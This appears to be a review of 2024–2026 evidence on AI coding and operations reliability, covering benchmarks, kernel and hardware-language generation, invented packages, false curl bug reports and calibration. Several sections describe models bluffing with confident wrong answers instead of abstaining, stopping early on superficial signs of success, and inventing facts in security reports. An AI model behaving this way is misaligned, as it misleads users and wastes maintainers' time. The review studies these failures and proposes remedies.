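A fair comparison of models uses the same benchmark version and harness. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, three Claude models ran the same 66 tasks in Claude Code. The share of tasks solved rose from 23.6% for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) to 53.9% for Opus 5 (July) and 64.8% for Opus 5.5 (September). The tasks are public, so some contamination is possible, although the benchmark's developers ask that nobody train on them.

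The order of the top models is less certain. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2% in Artificial Analysis's test but 60.9% in Snorkel AI's listing, a bigger difference than the one between first and third place.

Research on smaller agents suggests that they handle visible errors better than silent ones. *ReTerm* (2026) trained an agent to recover from its mistakes and studied its work on Terminal-Bench 2.0. For four of the five kinds of error, including bad plans, incomplete files and inadequate testing, the agent recovered at most 32% of the time. It did better only with misused commands, which often produce an error message.

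*Terminal-World* (2026) found a related problem in a 32-billion-parameter agent, which often stopped too early because it relied on superficial signs of success. Such an agent would probably accept the systemd unit with `MemoryMaximum=`, since the program starts normally. The frontier models may well do better, but neither study tested them.

### Finding the cause of an outage

Operating a system also means finding out why it has failed. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on 59 Kubernetes incidents. The agents use shell commands to search a saved snapshot of the system's alerts, logs and settings, then submit a list of the components that caused the failure. In one incident, a shop's web pages failed because a network policy blocked all the ports of the service behind them.

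An answer scores zero if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed components that are root causes. For example, if an incident has two root causes, an agent that names both but also lists two symptoms scores 50%.

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 47%, and GPT-5.5 had 46%. The share of incidents in which a model found every cause is at least as high as its average score and could be much higher, because an agent that always found every cause but listed as many wrong components as right ones would average 50%.

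Longer investigations didn't give better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to list symptoms as causes, or to list the tool the testers had used to create the fault. An engineer reading such a list can't tell the real causes from the extra ones without further work.

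By late November, the top score had risen to 56.2%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Step 5 Preview followed with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The newer GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns of any model, about 13 per incident, and didn't reach the top three. Scores have risen much more slowly than on Terminal-Bench 4.0, possibly because an agent can apply a fix in a running container and see whether it works, but can't test a diagnosis on a snapshot. Mistakes in the list of correct causes could also hold scores down, and there is no human score for comparison.

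An average over several systems may also be a poor guide to a system that wasn't in the test. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu (2026) examined other benchmarks for finding root causes, leaving out one system at a time and choosing the method with the best score on the rest. On up to 5 of 11 subsystems, this picked the method that did worse on the one left out, by as much as 24.8 percentage points.

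## Code for uncommon chips and hardware description languages

AI software runs as a series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and each operation needs a small program called a kernel. Kernels usually run on an accelerator, a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Nvidia's kernel language, CUDA, has plenty of public code, but AscendC, the language for Huawei's Ascend chips, has little, according to *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). An operation has the same correct result on every chip, so kernels allow a fairly direct comparison of how well models write code for common and uncommon platforms.

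### One operation on three chips

A CUDA kernel that adds two lists of 1,000 numbers runs many threads, each of which adds one pair. Threads come in blocks, here of 256, so the kernel needs four blocks, or 1,024 threads. The condition `if (idx < size)` keeps the 24 spare threads from reading and writing past the end of the lists.

In AscendC, the programmer also manages the chip's memory. The kernel cuts the lists into tiles, copies each tile into a small memory on the chip, takes it from a queue, does the addition and copies the result back. Pallas, a Python-based language for Google's chips, leaves most of this to the compiler. The central line of the Pallas kernel is `o_ref[...] = x + y`.

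*MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 285 tasks for each of these platforms. Each prompt included an addition kernel as an example, and the models had one attempt per task. The table shows the percentage of kernels that compiled and the percentage that were correct.

| Model | CUDA: compiled / correct | AscendC: compiled / correct | Pallas: compiled / correct |
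|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 / 52.6 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 81.4 / 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.3 / 47.0 | 5.3 / 2.1 | 99.6 / 8.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 79.3 / 44.2 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 93.0 / 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 / 23.2 | 2.5 / 1.8 | 97.2 / 6.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.3 / 22.5 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 89.8 / 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 / 21.4 | 10.2 / 2.5 | 70.9 / 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 66.0 / 15.8 | 2.8 / 1.8 | 94.7 / 4.6 |

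On AscendC, 74.8% of the failed compilations produced an error containing "no member named", meaning the code used a name that doesn't exist. For example, one kernel called `AscendC::Softmax`, a plausible name for a function that Huawei doesn't provide. Models made the same kind of mistake with rare cloud functions. On Pallas, the most common error was passing an argument that the function doesn't accept. This error appeared only when the program ran, because Python checks little in advance.

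These errors are easy to notice. Silent errors were more common on CUDA, because far more of the code ran. About half of Claude Sonnet 4's compiled CUDA kernels were wrong. Across the models, 53% of the compiled CUDA kernels that failed returned wrong numbers.

Some wrong kernels may also have counted as correct. Wen and colleagues accepted an output if its error was no more than 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. If every correct value were about 0.001, a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that this widely used tolerance lets some incorrect kernels through, and adds a check on relative error.

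DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came first on CUDA and last on Pallas. Wen and colleagues suggest that it is prone to inventing facts and saw little AscendC or Pallas code in training. Reasoning can still help on platforms with little training code, since switching it on roughly doubled Qwen3-235B's score on both CUDA and Pallas. The seven AscendC scores correspond to between two and seven solved tasks each, too few to rank the models.

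Models did much better with a more relevant example. For 52 of the tasks, Wen and colleagues replaced the addition kernel with one from the task's own category, such as matrix multiplication. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 14 of these tasks on AscendC, up from 6, and Qwen3-235B with reasoning solved 27 on Pallas, up from 11. GPT-4o solved 6 of the 17 matrix multiplication tasks on AscendC, where no model had solved any with the addition example. Some of the improvement may come from closely copying the example. The AscendC example for reductions, such as summing along one dimension, used a two-dimensional array, and many of the models' kernels then mishandled three-dimensional arrays. The three best models still solved none of the reduction tasks.

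### Verilog and its less common relatives

Engineers design digital circuits in hardware description languages. Verilog is the most common, and VHDL is similar but has stricter rules about data types. With Chisel, the engineer writes a Scala program that generates a circuit, and PyMTL3 works the same way in Python. In Bluespec, the engineer writes rules and the compiler schedules them. High-level synthesis (HLS) tools turn ordinary C into a circuit.

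*From Natural Language to Silicon* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 on 202 design tasks in March 2026. A compiler turned each design into Verilog, and a simulator tested it. The table combines the three models' results, for a total of 606 attempts in each language.

| Language | Failed before simulation | Failed in simulation | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
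| Verilog | 0 | 89 | 517 (85%) |
| VHDL | 112 | 120 | 374 (62%) |
| Chisel | 192 | 92 | 322 (53%) |
| Bluespec | 160 | 124 | 322 (53%) |
| PyMTL3 | 239 | 108 | 259 (43%) |
| HLS C | 8 | 565 | 33 (5%) |

Fu and colleagues calculate pass rates only for designs that reached simulation, which makes the rarer languages look better. Claude scored 85.4% in Chisel and 87.6% in Verilog by that measure, but its Chisel score over all 202 tasks was 52.0%. Counting every task also weakens their conclusion that the language matters far more than the model, since GPT-5.4 solved 112 tasks in PyMTL3 and Gemini only 54. Still, all three models did best in Verilog.

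Nearly all of the gap between Chisel and Verilog arose before simulation, at a stage where the errors are visible. This fits older results. *ReChisel* (2025) found that a large share of errors in Chisel code occurred during compilation. *Enabling New HDLs with Agents* (2025) describes wrong syntax and a naming problem in which Chisel's compiler adds `io_` to the names of a circuit's connections, so even a correct adder can fail an automatic comparison with hand-written Verilog.

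Some mistakes that Verilog might let through cause compile errors in VHDL, which has stricter rules. *VHDLSuite* (2026) lists errors in typing, declaration, initialisation and structure that tests written for Verilog may miss. But stricter checking can't fully explain the models' worse results in VHDL, since more VHDL designs than Verilog designs also failed in simulation.

The comparison has biases in both directions. The tasks come from public Verilog benchmarks, so contamination may have raised the Verilog scores. But models had up to two attempts to repair a design that failed simulation, and they made these repairs in the compiled Verilog, so the scores for the rarer languages partly reflect work in Verilog.

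### How far agents and training close the gap

Most 2026 work on uncommon chips gives models written expertise, compiler feedback, or training on that feedback. Zhou and colleagues at Huawei did all three. They trained Qwen3.6-35B to write Ascend kernels in Triton, a kernel language that several chipmakers' compilers support. During training, the model could look up Ascend documentation, test its kernel and revise it. A kernel that compiled and passed half of the correctness tests earned 0.47 points, while a fully correct one earned at least 0.90, and up to 1.30 if it was fast. Partial credit matters because most early attempts fail, and a model learns little if they all score zero.

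The next table shows the number of correct kernels. The harness supplied the tests and the documentation.

| Qwen3.6-35B | KernelBench level 1 (100 tasks) | Level 2 (100) | Level 3 (50) | NPUKernelBench (95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, main comparison | 20 | 1 | Not tested | 25 |
| Untrained, several rounds without the harness | 49 | 7 | 4 | 25 |
| Untrained, with the harness | 71 | 34 | 2 | 51 |
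| Trained | 73 | 35 | 10 | 68 |

The main result is a rise from 20 to 73 on level 1, but the untrained model reached 71 with the harness. Zhou and colleagues treat that test as separate from the main comparison, so the conditions may differ. On NPUKernelBench, where both comparisons have the same untrained baseline, the harness accounts for 26 of the 43 extra kernels and training for the other 17. Correct kernels were often slow, and only 23 of the trained model's level 1 kernels ran faster than PyTorch, the standard software for such operations.

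Pan and colleagues, also at Huawei, used existing models in an agent workflow with a shared collection of lessons from earlier runs. The kernels it produced for 53 AscendC operations passed all 1,060 standard test cases and 98.3% of 4,240 hidden ones. Both rates are much higher than the 2.5% that the best model managed in 2025, although the tasks and the chip were different. The scores use the best submission for each operation, so they don't measure how often a single run succeeds. For 15 of the 53 operations, even that submission failed at least one hidden case, and a developer who relied on the standard tests alone could miss such errors.

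Moore Threads, another Chinese chip maker, trained models for its own platform, MUSA. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *MusaCoder* that their 9-billion-parameter model matched or beat leading closed models on kernels for CUDA and MUSA. Early in the project, accuracy was near zero on several basic kinds of operation, especially convolutions, which slide a small filter over an image or other data. The top three models in Wen and colleagues' tests also averaged only 13.7% on convolutions in CUDA, so some kernels are hard even on the most familiar platform.

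Models also have trouble making a correct kernel faster. *AscendGYM* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, started with 17 working Ascend kernels. About 70% of the combinations of model and harness averaged less than a 1.2x speedup. Without the same test on Nvidia chips, it is unclear how much of the difficulty is specific to Ascend.

### Whether the gains carry over

Neither training study answers this. Zhou and colleagues tested only on Ascend and left other chips to future work, and Cheng and colleagues trained on both platforms they tested.

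*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing the same 110 operations in Triton for six makes of chip. AutoKernel, a specialised kernel-writing agent running GLM-5.0, solved 87% on Nvidia chips but only 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved between 83% and 96% on every make, but it used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other chips as on Nvidia. Most of these results come from single runs.

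Code developed on one chip can fail even on a similar one. Pan and colleagues' agent tuned one kernel on an Ascend chip with 48 vector cores. The official grading used a chip with 40, and the first submission failed 12 of 20 cases because two parts of the program used inconsistent memory layouts.

Notes that a model writes while working in one language can help or hurt its work in another. *MetaKernelBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 74 problems in two specialised languages for the same Nvidia chip, CuTe DSL and TIRx. After each attempt, the model passed its notes, but no code, to a fresh attempt in the other language. A combined score for correctness and speed changed by between −19% and +29%, depending on the model and the direction. Four models gained in both directions, but in every case the notes made the result worse on at least 16% of problems. For five of the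 six models, notes that ruled out alternatives without good evidence were more common where the result got worse.

Translating existing code may be the easiest way for a model to write for a new platform. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) gave models a working CUDA kernel to convert into MACA, the language of the chip maker MetaX. DeepSeek-V3.2, with no special MACA training, averaged about 98% correct. The two languages are probably similar enough that much of the work is substitution, so the result may not hold for AscendC.

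### Scarcity and the other explanations

Wen and colleagues attribute the poor AscendC and Pallas results to limited training data, but they didn't measure it. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) names three causes together: an unusual programming model, few public examples and sparse documentation. The available comparisons only partly separate these causes.

A weak or unfamiliar compiler can lower scores even in a language the model knows. Without feedback, Opus 4.6 solved between 37% and 46% of Zang and colleagues' Triton tasks on each of six chips, and its score on Nvidia was not the highest. An uncommon chip alone therefore did little to lower scores. But the Moore Threads compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On Iluvatar, at least 10 of the 110 operations ran into unsupported features, and the compiler also crashed. These problems plausibly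 explain the sharp drop in AutoKernel's score on Iluvatar, though the same chip barely affected some other agents.

HLS C is the clearest case of failures that aren't mainly caused by the language's scarcity. C is one of the most common programming languages, and the HLS tool converted 598 of the 606 programs. But the resulting circuits wait for a start signal and indicate when they finish, while the tests were written for ordinary Verilog circuits. Most of the failures are therefore probably weak evidence about the models' ability to write C.

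The programming model seems to matter too. Pallas and AscendC code are both scarce, yet every model did better in Pallas, where the compiler manages memory. Pallas kernels are also written in Python, so the models' familiarity with Python could also explain the difference. In *AscendCraft*, models drafted each kernel in a simpler language and then converted it to AscendC in stages, much as the Brainfuck agents relied on Python. About 46% of the resulting kernels matched or beat PyTorch's speed.

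Documentation is the best-supported remedy. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier system, AgenticCANN, in which expert notes on AscendC raised the success rate on simple operations from 57% to 86%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all 74 problems in both specialised languages without notes from earlier attempts. It had offline documentation and up to ten rounds of feedback, and it could leave part of each problem to PyTorch.

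Good documentation can make up for scarce training data, so better results with documentation don't rule out scarcity as the original cause of failure. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. With documentation and feedback, their model solved 51 of the 95 NPUKernelBench tasks before practicing on Ascend kernels and 68 afterward. More exposure therefore seems to help even when the model already has the relevant facts, although the practice may also have taught it to use its harness better.

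## Invented packages and false bug reports in everyday use

Models also invent names in Python and JavaScript, two of the languages they handle best. Programs in these languages rely on packages, bundles of code that other people have published in a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) gave 16 models ordinary programming questions and checked whether the recommended packages existed.

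One study collected 576,000 code samples. For each sample, the researchers looked for install commands and asked the model twice which packages the task needed. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were not in the registries. There were 205,474 distinct invented names among them. On average, the commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models 21.7%. But the open models were fairly small and ran in a compressed form, so the gap may be due more to size than to openness.

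### Why an invented name is a security risk

Suppose a model tells a developer to run `pip install acme-log-reader`, and no package has that name. The command fails with an error message, so the mistake is easy to notice. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and the registry does not review first uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). If an attacker has published malware as `acme-log-reader`, the same command succeeds without an error and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the word "slopsquatting" for this attack.

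To exploit an invented package, an attacker has to predict the name a model will invent and register it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the stable names by asking a model common questions. Checking that a package exists doesn't help once the attacker has registered it.

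Most of the invented names did not closely resemble the names of real packages. Almost half of the invented Python names differed from the closest real one by at least six characters, and 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

Churilov checked how often somebody registers such names. Of 2,282 names that models invented in April 2026, 25 (1.1%) were in a registry about six months later. At least one had contained malware, but the others may be harmless because researchers also reserve names to protect users. The models also still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov didn't measure how many developers installed any of these packages, so the size of the harm is unknown.

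### Rates for newer models

Churilov reused the 2024 prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.63% (Haiku) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages named did not exist, and 2.15% to 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented package. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

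The lowest rate in 2024 was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo, and Churilov concludes that frontier models have stayed at about that level. The two studies extracted package names differently, however, which weakens the comparison. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. Spracklen and colleagues had rejected import statements because the name in the code often differs from the name of the package. For example, `import yaml` is correct Python, but the package is called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as invented packages, and fixing this along with some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

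The five models also weren't the strongest available, and they couldn't look up packages. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting and gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models had an average hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented nearly half of the packages it named. Retrieving package information before answering cut the average to 11.5%. These rates also depend on the definition, since counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages would have raised the 24.7% average to 32.3%.

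Training can also lower the rate of invented packages, but it can make the model worse at coding. Spracklen and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages, and its rate dropped from 16.1% to 2.7%. Its score on a standard coding test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### Newer and rarer subjects

Spracklen and colleagues didn't test whether models invent packages more often when requests are rarer. They took half of their questions from popular topics on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and had a model write the other half from descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each language. This left out most unusual subjects, so the reported rates may be too low for people who work on them. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that earlier studies didn't settle the question for less-studied languages, and extends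 the work to Rust.

The study also tested newer subjects. All 16 models invented more packages, by about 10% on average, when the question or package had become popular in 2023. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, but the rest of the paper contradicts it. The obvious explanation is that the models' training data ended too early.

Churilov's results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The table shows the percentage of invented packages across the five newer models, for which 2023 was no longer recent.

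| Source of the question | Popular over all earlier years | Popular in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 2.28 | 3.10 |
| Written from package descriptions | 4.79 | 5.44 |

The 2023 questions still produced more invented names. They were based on packages that had only recently become popular, which may have fewer tutorials and examples than long-popular ones, even in newer training data. This scarcity could explain the difference, but neither study counted training documents. The 2023 questions could also be harder.

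The effect can be extreme for very recent material. When a user gives only a project's name, models have to guess which GitHub account owns it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that they guessed wrong for 92% of recent trending projects.

### The flood of false reports at curl

A false claim about a security flaw can take hours to disprove, much longer than the seconds needed to detect a missing package. curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. From 2019, the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit.

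Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, described some of the first convincing false reports in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a post from January 2024. One report claimed that curl's WebSocket code could write past the end of a buffer, and included details and a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and couldn't find the problem. The reporter answered follow-up questions with more invented details, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. Bad reports used to be easy to spot, but this one looked better than the average first report from a newcomer.

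The false reports became more common in 2025. In May, a report about a function that curl doesn't contain led to new rules, according to heise's *cURL maintainer*. Reporters had to say whether they had used AI, and the project banned anyone who sent "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written reports. But Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that people soon stopped admitting they used AI, and that bans and public shaming didn't stop the reports.

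Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the year's submissions to curl, as of July, were AI slop and about 5% were real vulnerabilities. Up to January 2024, the curl team had confirmed 64 of 415 reports, or 15%. Obvious slop made up only a fifth of submissions, so it can't account for the whole drop from 15% to 5%, though some of the other bad reports may have involved AI too.

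Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 for each real vulnerability if one report in twenty is valid. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg says that for some reports the first assessment alone could last several days.

The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026 and left HackerOne, the website that handled them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), slides from a talk, Stenberg examines one false report in which the function, the debugger session and the crash were all made up.

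### Accurate reports and exaggerated severity

Curl received useful reports of AI-found bugs even while false ones were still flooding in. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes from that list. The quality of reports therefore depended on the tool and the person using it, as well as the year. By October 2026, engineers at the security company Aisle had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl with their own AI tools, more than any other group or person, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026).

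Ordinary submissions improved in March 2026, when curl returned to HackerOne, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities soon recovered to about 15%. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that slop had practically disappeared since the spring, even though every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI.

Better models could plausibly explain the improvement, but curl had also stopped paying rewards shortly before it, which removed a motive for sending in guesses. It is hard to separate the two explanations using one project. The problem seems to continue elsewhere. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) cites Google's decision to pause product submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026, and a news report that linked the pause to AI spam.

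The remaining weakness is in telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. The table shows results from four AI-assisted scans of curl in 2026. Aisle reported its own results, and Stenberg reported the others.

| Month | Scan | Problems reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos | 5 | 1 |
| June | A security engineer, presumably with OpenAI models | 22 | 1 |
| August | Aisle | 29 | 6 |
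| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

The June figure comes from Stenberg's weekly report of 12 June 2026, so the team may have confirmed more of those problems later. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) classifies the November scan's 45 findings as 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 that weren't bugs, and 1 that was completely wrong. The wrong one recommended replacing safe code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 findings identified a real problem, but only 5 deserved the label "vulnerability". The project had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the scanner looks somewhat worse than it would have earlier in the year.

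A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more in curl. Aisle's system then found six vulnerabilities within days, as Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort works for Aisle and has an interest in the comparison, but curl's maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability.

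Accurate reports also take time to handle. According to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026, curl had been receiving about ten a day, compared with about two a week in the first half of 2025. The team responded by moving all low- and medium-severity reports to its public bug tracker, where anyone can help.

### Unknown models and uncounted attempts

These accounts are good evidence of harms that no benchmark measures, such as the hours volunteers spend on claims that turn out to be false. They are much weaker evidence about any particular model, because reporters rarely say which one they used, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have said which one runs its scanner. A false report from 2026 could come from the newest model or from a small one running on a laptop.

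The errors that careful users catch also go unrecorded. A developer who notices that a package doesn't exist picks another one, and a researcher who tests a suspected flaw and finds nothing has no reason to contact curl's maintainers. The false reports that maintainers see therefore come disproportionately from people who didn't check.

The number of attempts is also unreported, as it is for most announced cryptographic attacks. Ten false reports could come from twenty conversations with a model or twenty thousand, and Aisle reported 35 vulnerabilities without saying how many leads its engineers discarded. Spracklen and colleagues know exactly how many prompts they sent, but not how many real developers would have installed the invented packages.

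curl may not be typical either. HackerOne's figures showed its reports rising sharply during 2025, while other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, saw little change. *Copilot or Culprit?* covers much more ground, with 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. Reports in which AI helped to reproduce or diagnose the bug were more likely to be valid. This is only a correlation, because people who take the trouble to reproduce a bug are probably more careful in other ways.

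The invented packages seen in everyday use resemble the invented cloud functions in the controlled API-frequency experiment, and looking up the real names reduces both. Stenberg finds that AI-written reports now often include working code that triggers the bug but misjudge how serious it is. Running the code shows whether the bug exists, but assessing its severity requires judgement. Similarly, some of the valid files in the Terraform tests were incorrect.

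The curl reports are weaker evidence about unfamiliar fields. curl is one of the most closely studied programs in the world and is written in C, so scarce training data is a poor explanation for the early false reports. The reporters probably either used models that couldn't run the code or didn't ask the models to run it.

Field evidence also goes out of date quickly. Churilov's tests used models released by March 2026, and there seem to be no comparable figures for the strongest models of late 2026. In May 2025, Stenberg said that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI. The first arrived that August, from a Google team.

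## Whether models signal that they may be wrong

Curl's maintainers could have dismissed many of the false reports sooner if each had come with an honest estimate of its chance of being right. Such a warning tells the reader which answers to check, though it doesn't correct them. A model's warning can be a confidence level or an abstention, which is a refusal to answer or a response such as "I don't know."

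### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about server settings. It gets 54 right out of the 60 it answers with 90% confidence, and 20 right out of the 40 it answers with 50% confidence. This model is calibrated, so its confidence can be used to decide when it should abstain.

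| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| Answer only at 90% confidence | 54 | 6 | 40 |

The second policy gives 20 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones. This is a good trade if using a wrong setting is worse than having to look up the right one.

A model can be calibrated without helping users tell which answers to check. If it gives 74% confidence to each of 100 answers and 74 are right, it is calibrated, but every answer looks equally reliable. Good calibration on average can also hide overconfidence about rare subjects. If a model gives 90% confidence to its answers to 90 common questions and 10 rare ones, and gets 86 of the common ones and 4 of the rare ones right, it is right 90% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on the rare questions.

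Post-training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's results, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model's probabilities can also show uncertainty when its answer doesn't, as GPT-4o's did for rare cloud functions.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, the model in the example scores 74 if it answers everything and 54 if it abstains when unsure. Any guess that might be right has a positive expected score, so guessing is always better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise models for such tests, and that this encourages the models to bluff like students in an exam.

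Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains false statements. Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better when the search finds nothing. The argument shows why guessing can raise a model's score, but they don't measure how much of current models' guessing it explains.

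Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the instructions. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

for answering, and zero for abstaining. Answering is worthwhile if the expression is positive, which means that p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, or simply p > t.

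For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. In the server example, answering everything now scores 74 − 78 = −4, while abstaining when unsure scores 54 − 18 = 36.

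Some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream AI benchmarks to do the same, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. It also matters that the instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers, because that depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Fewer refusals in larger models

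*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined several model families as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. The early models often avoided questions, and did so more than the later ones. According to the summary *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, the later models gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often, and human supervisors frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions.

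The models did better on questions that people found easy, but the larger models still made mistakes on them, so users couldn't assume that an answer to a simple question was right. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, an outside researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the larger models tended to do better on difficult tasks. "Less reliable" therefore doesn't mean less accurate overall. The study predates nearly all reasoning models, so it is evidence about an earlier way of building models.

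### A test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. A wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. In the server example, both policies have a net score of 48, because the model is 50% confident on the 40 questions where they differ.

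The test also reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully right, including abstentions. This rate would be 26/26 = 100% for the model that answers everything and 6/46 = 13% for the one that abstains when unsure.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists results from about the end of October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and the next table compares it with Gemini 4 Carbon. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published ones, using the definitions above.

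| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 therefore gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when it didn't give a right one. It gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

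A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers few questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, answering 57% of the questions correctly, and that the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. An easier test doesn't explain the rise to 68%, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Leaked questions are also an unlikely explanation, because net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

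Artificial Analysis also breaks the results down by subject and, within software engineering, by programming language. It normalises the scores within each subject, so the breakdown shows which models do best in a language but not whether models are less reliable in rare languages than in common ones.

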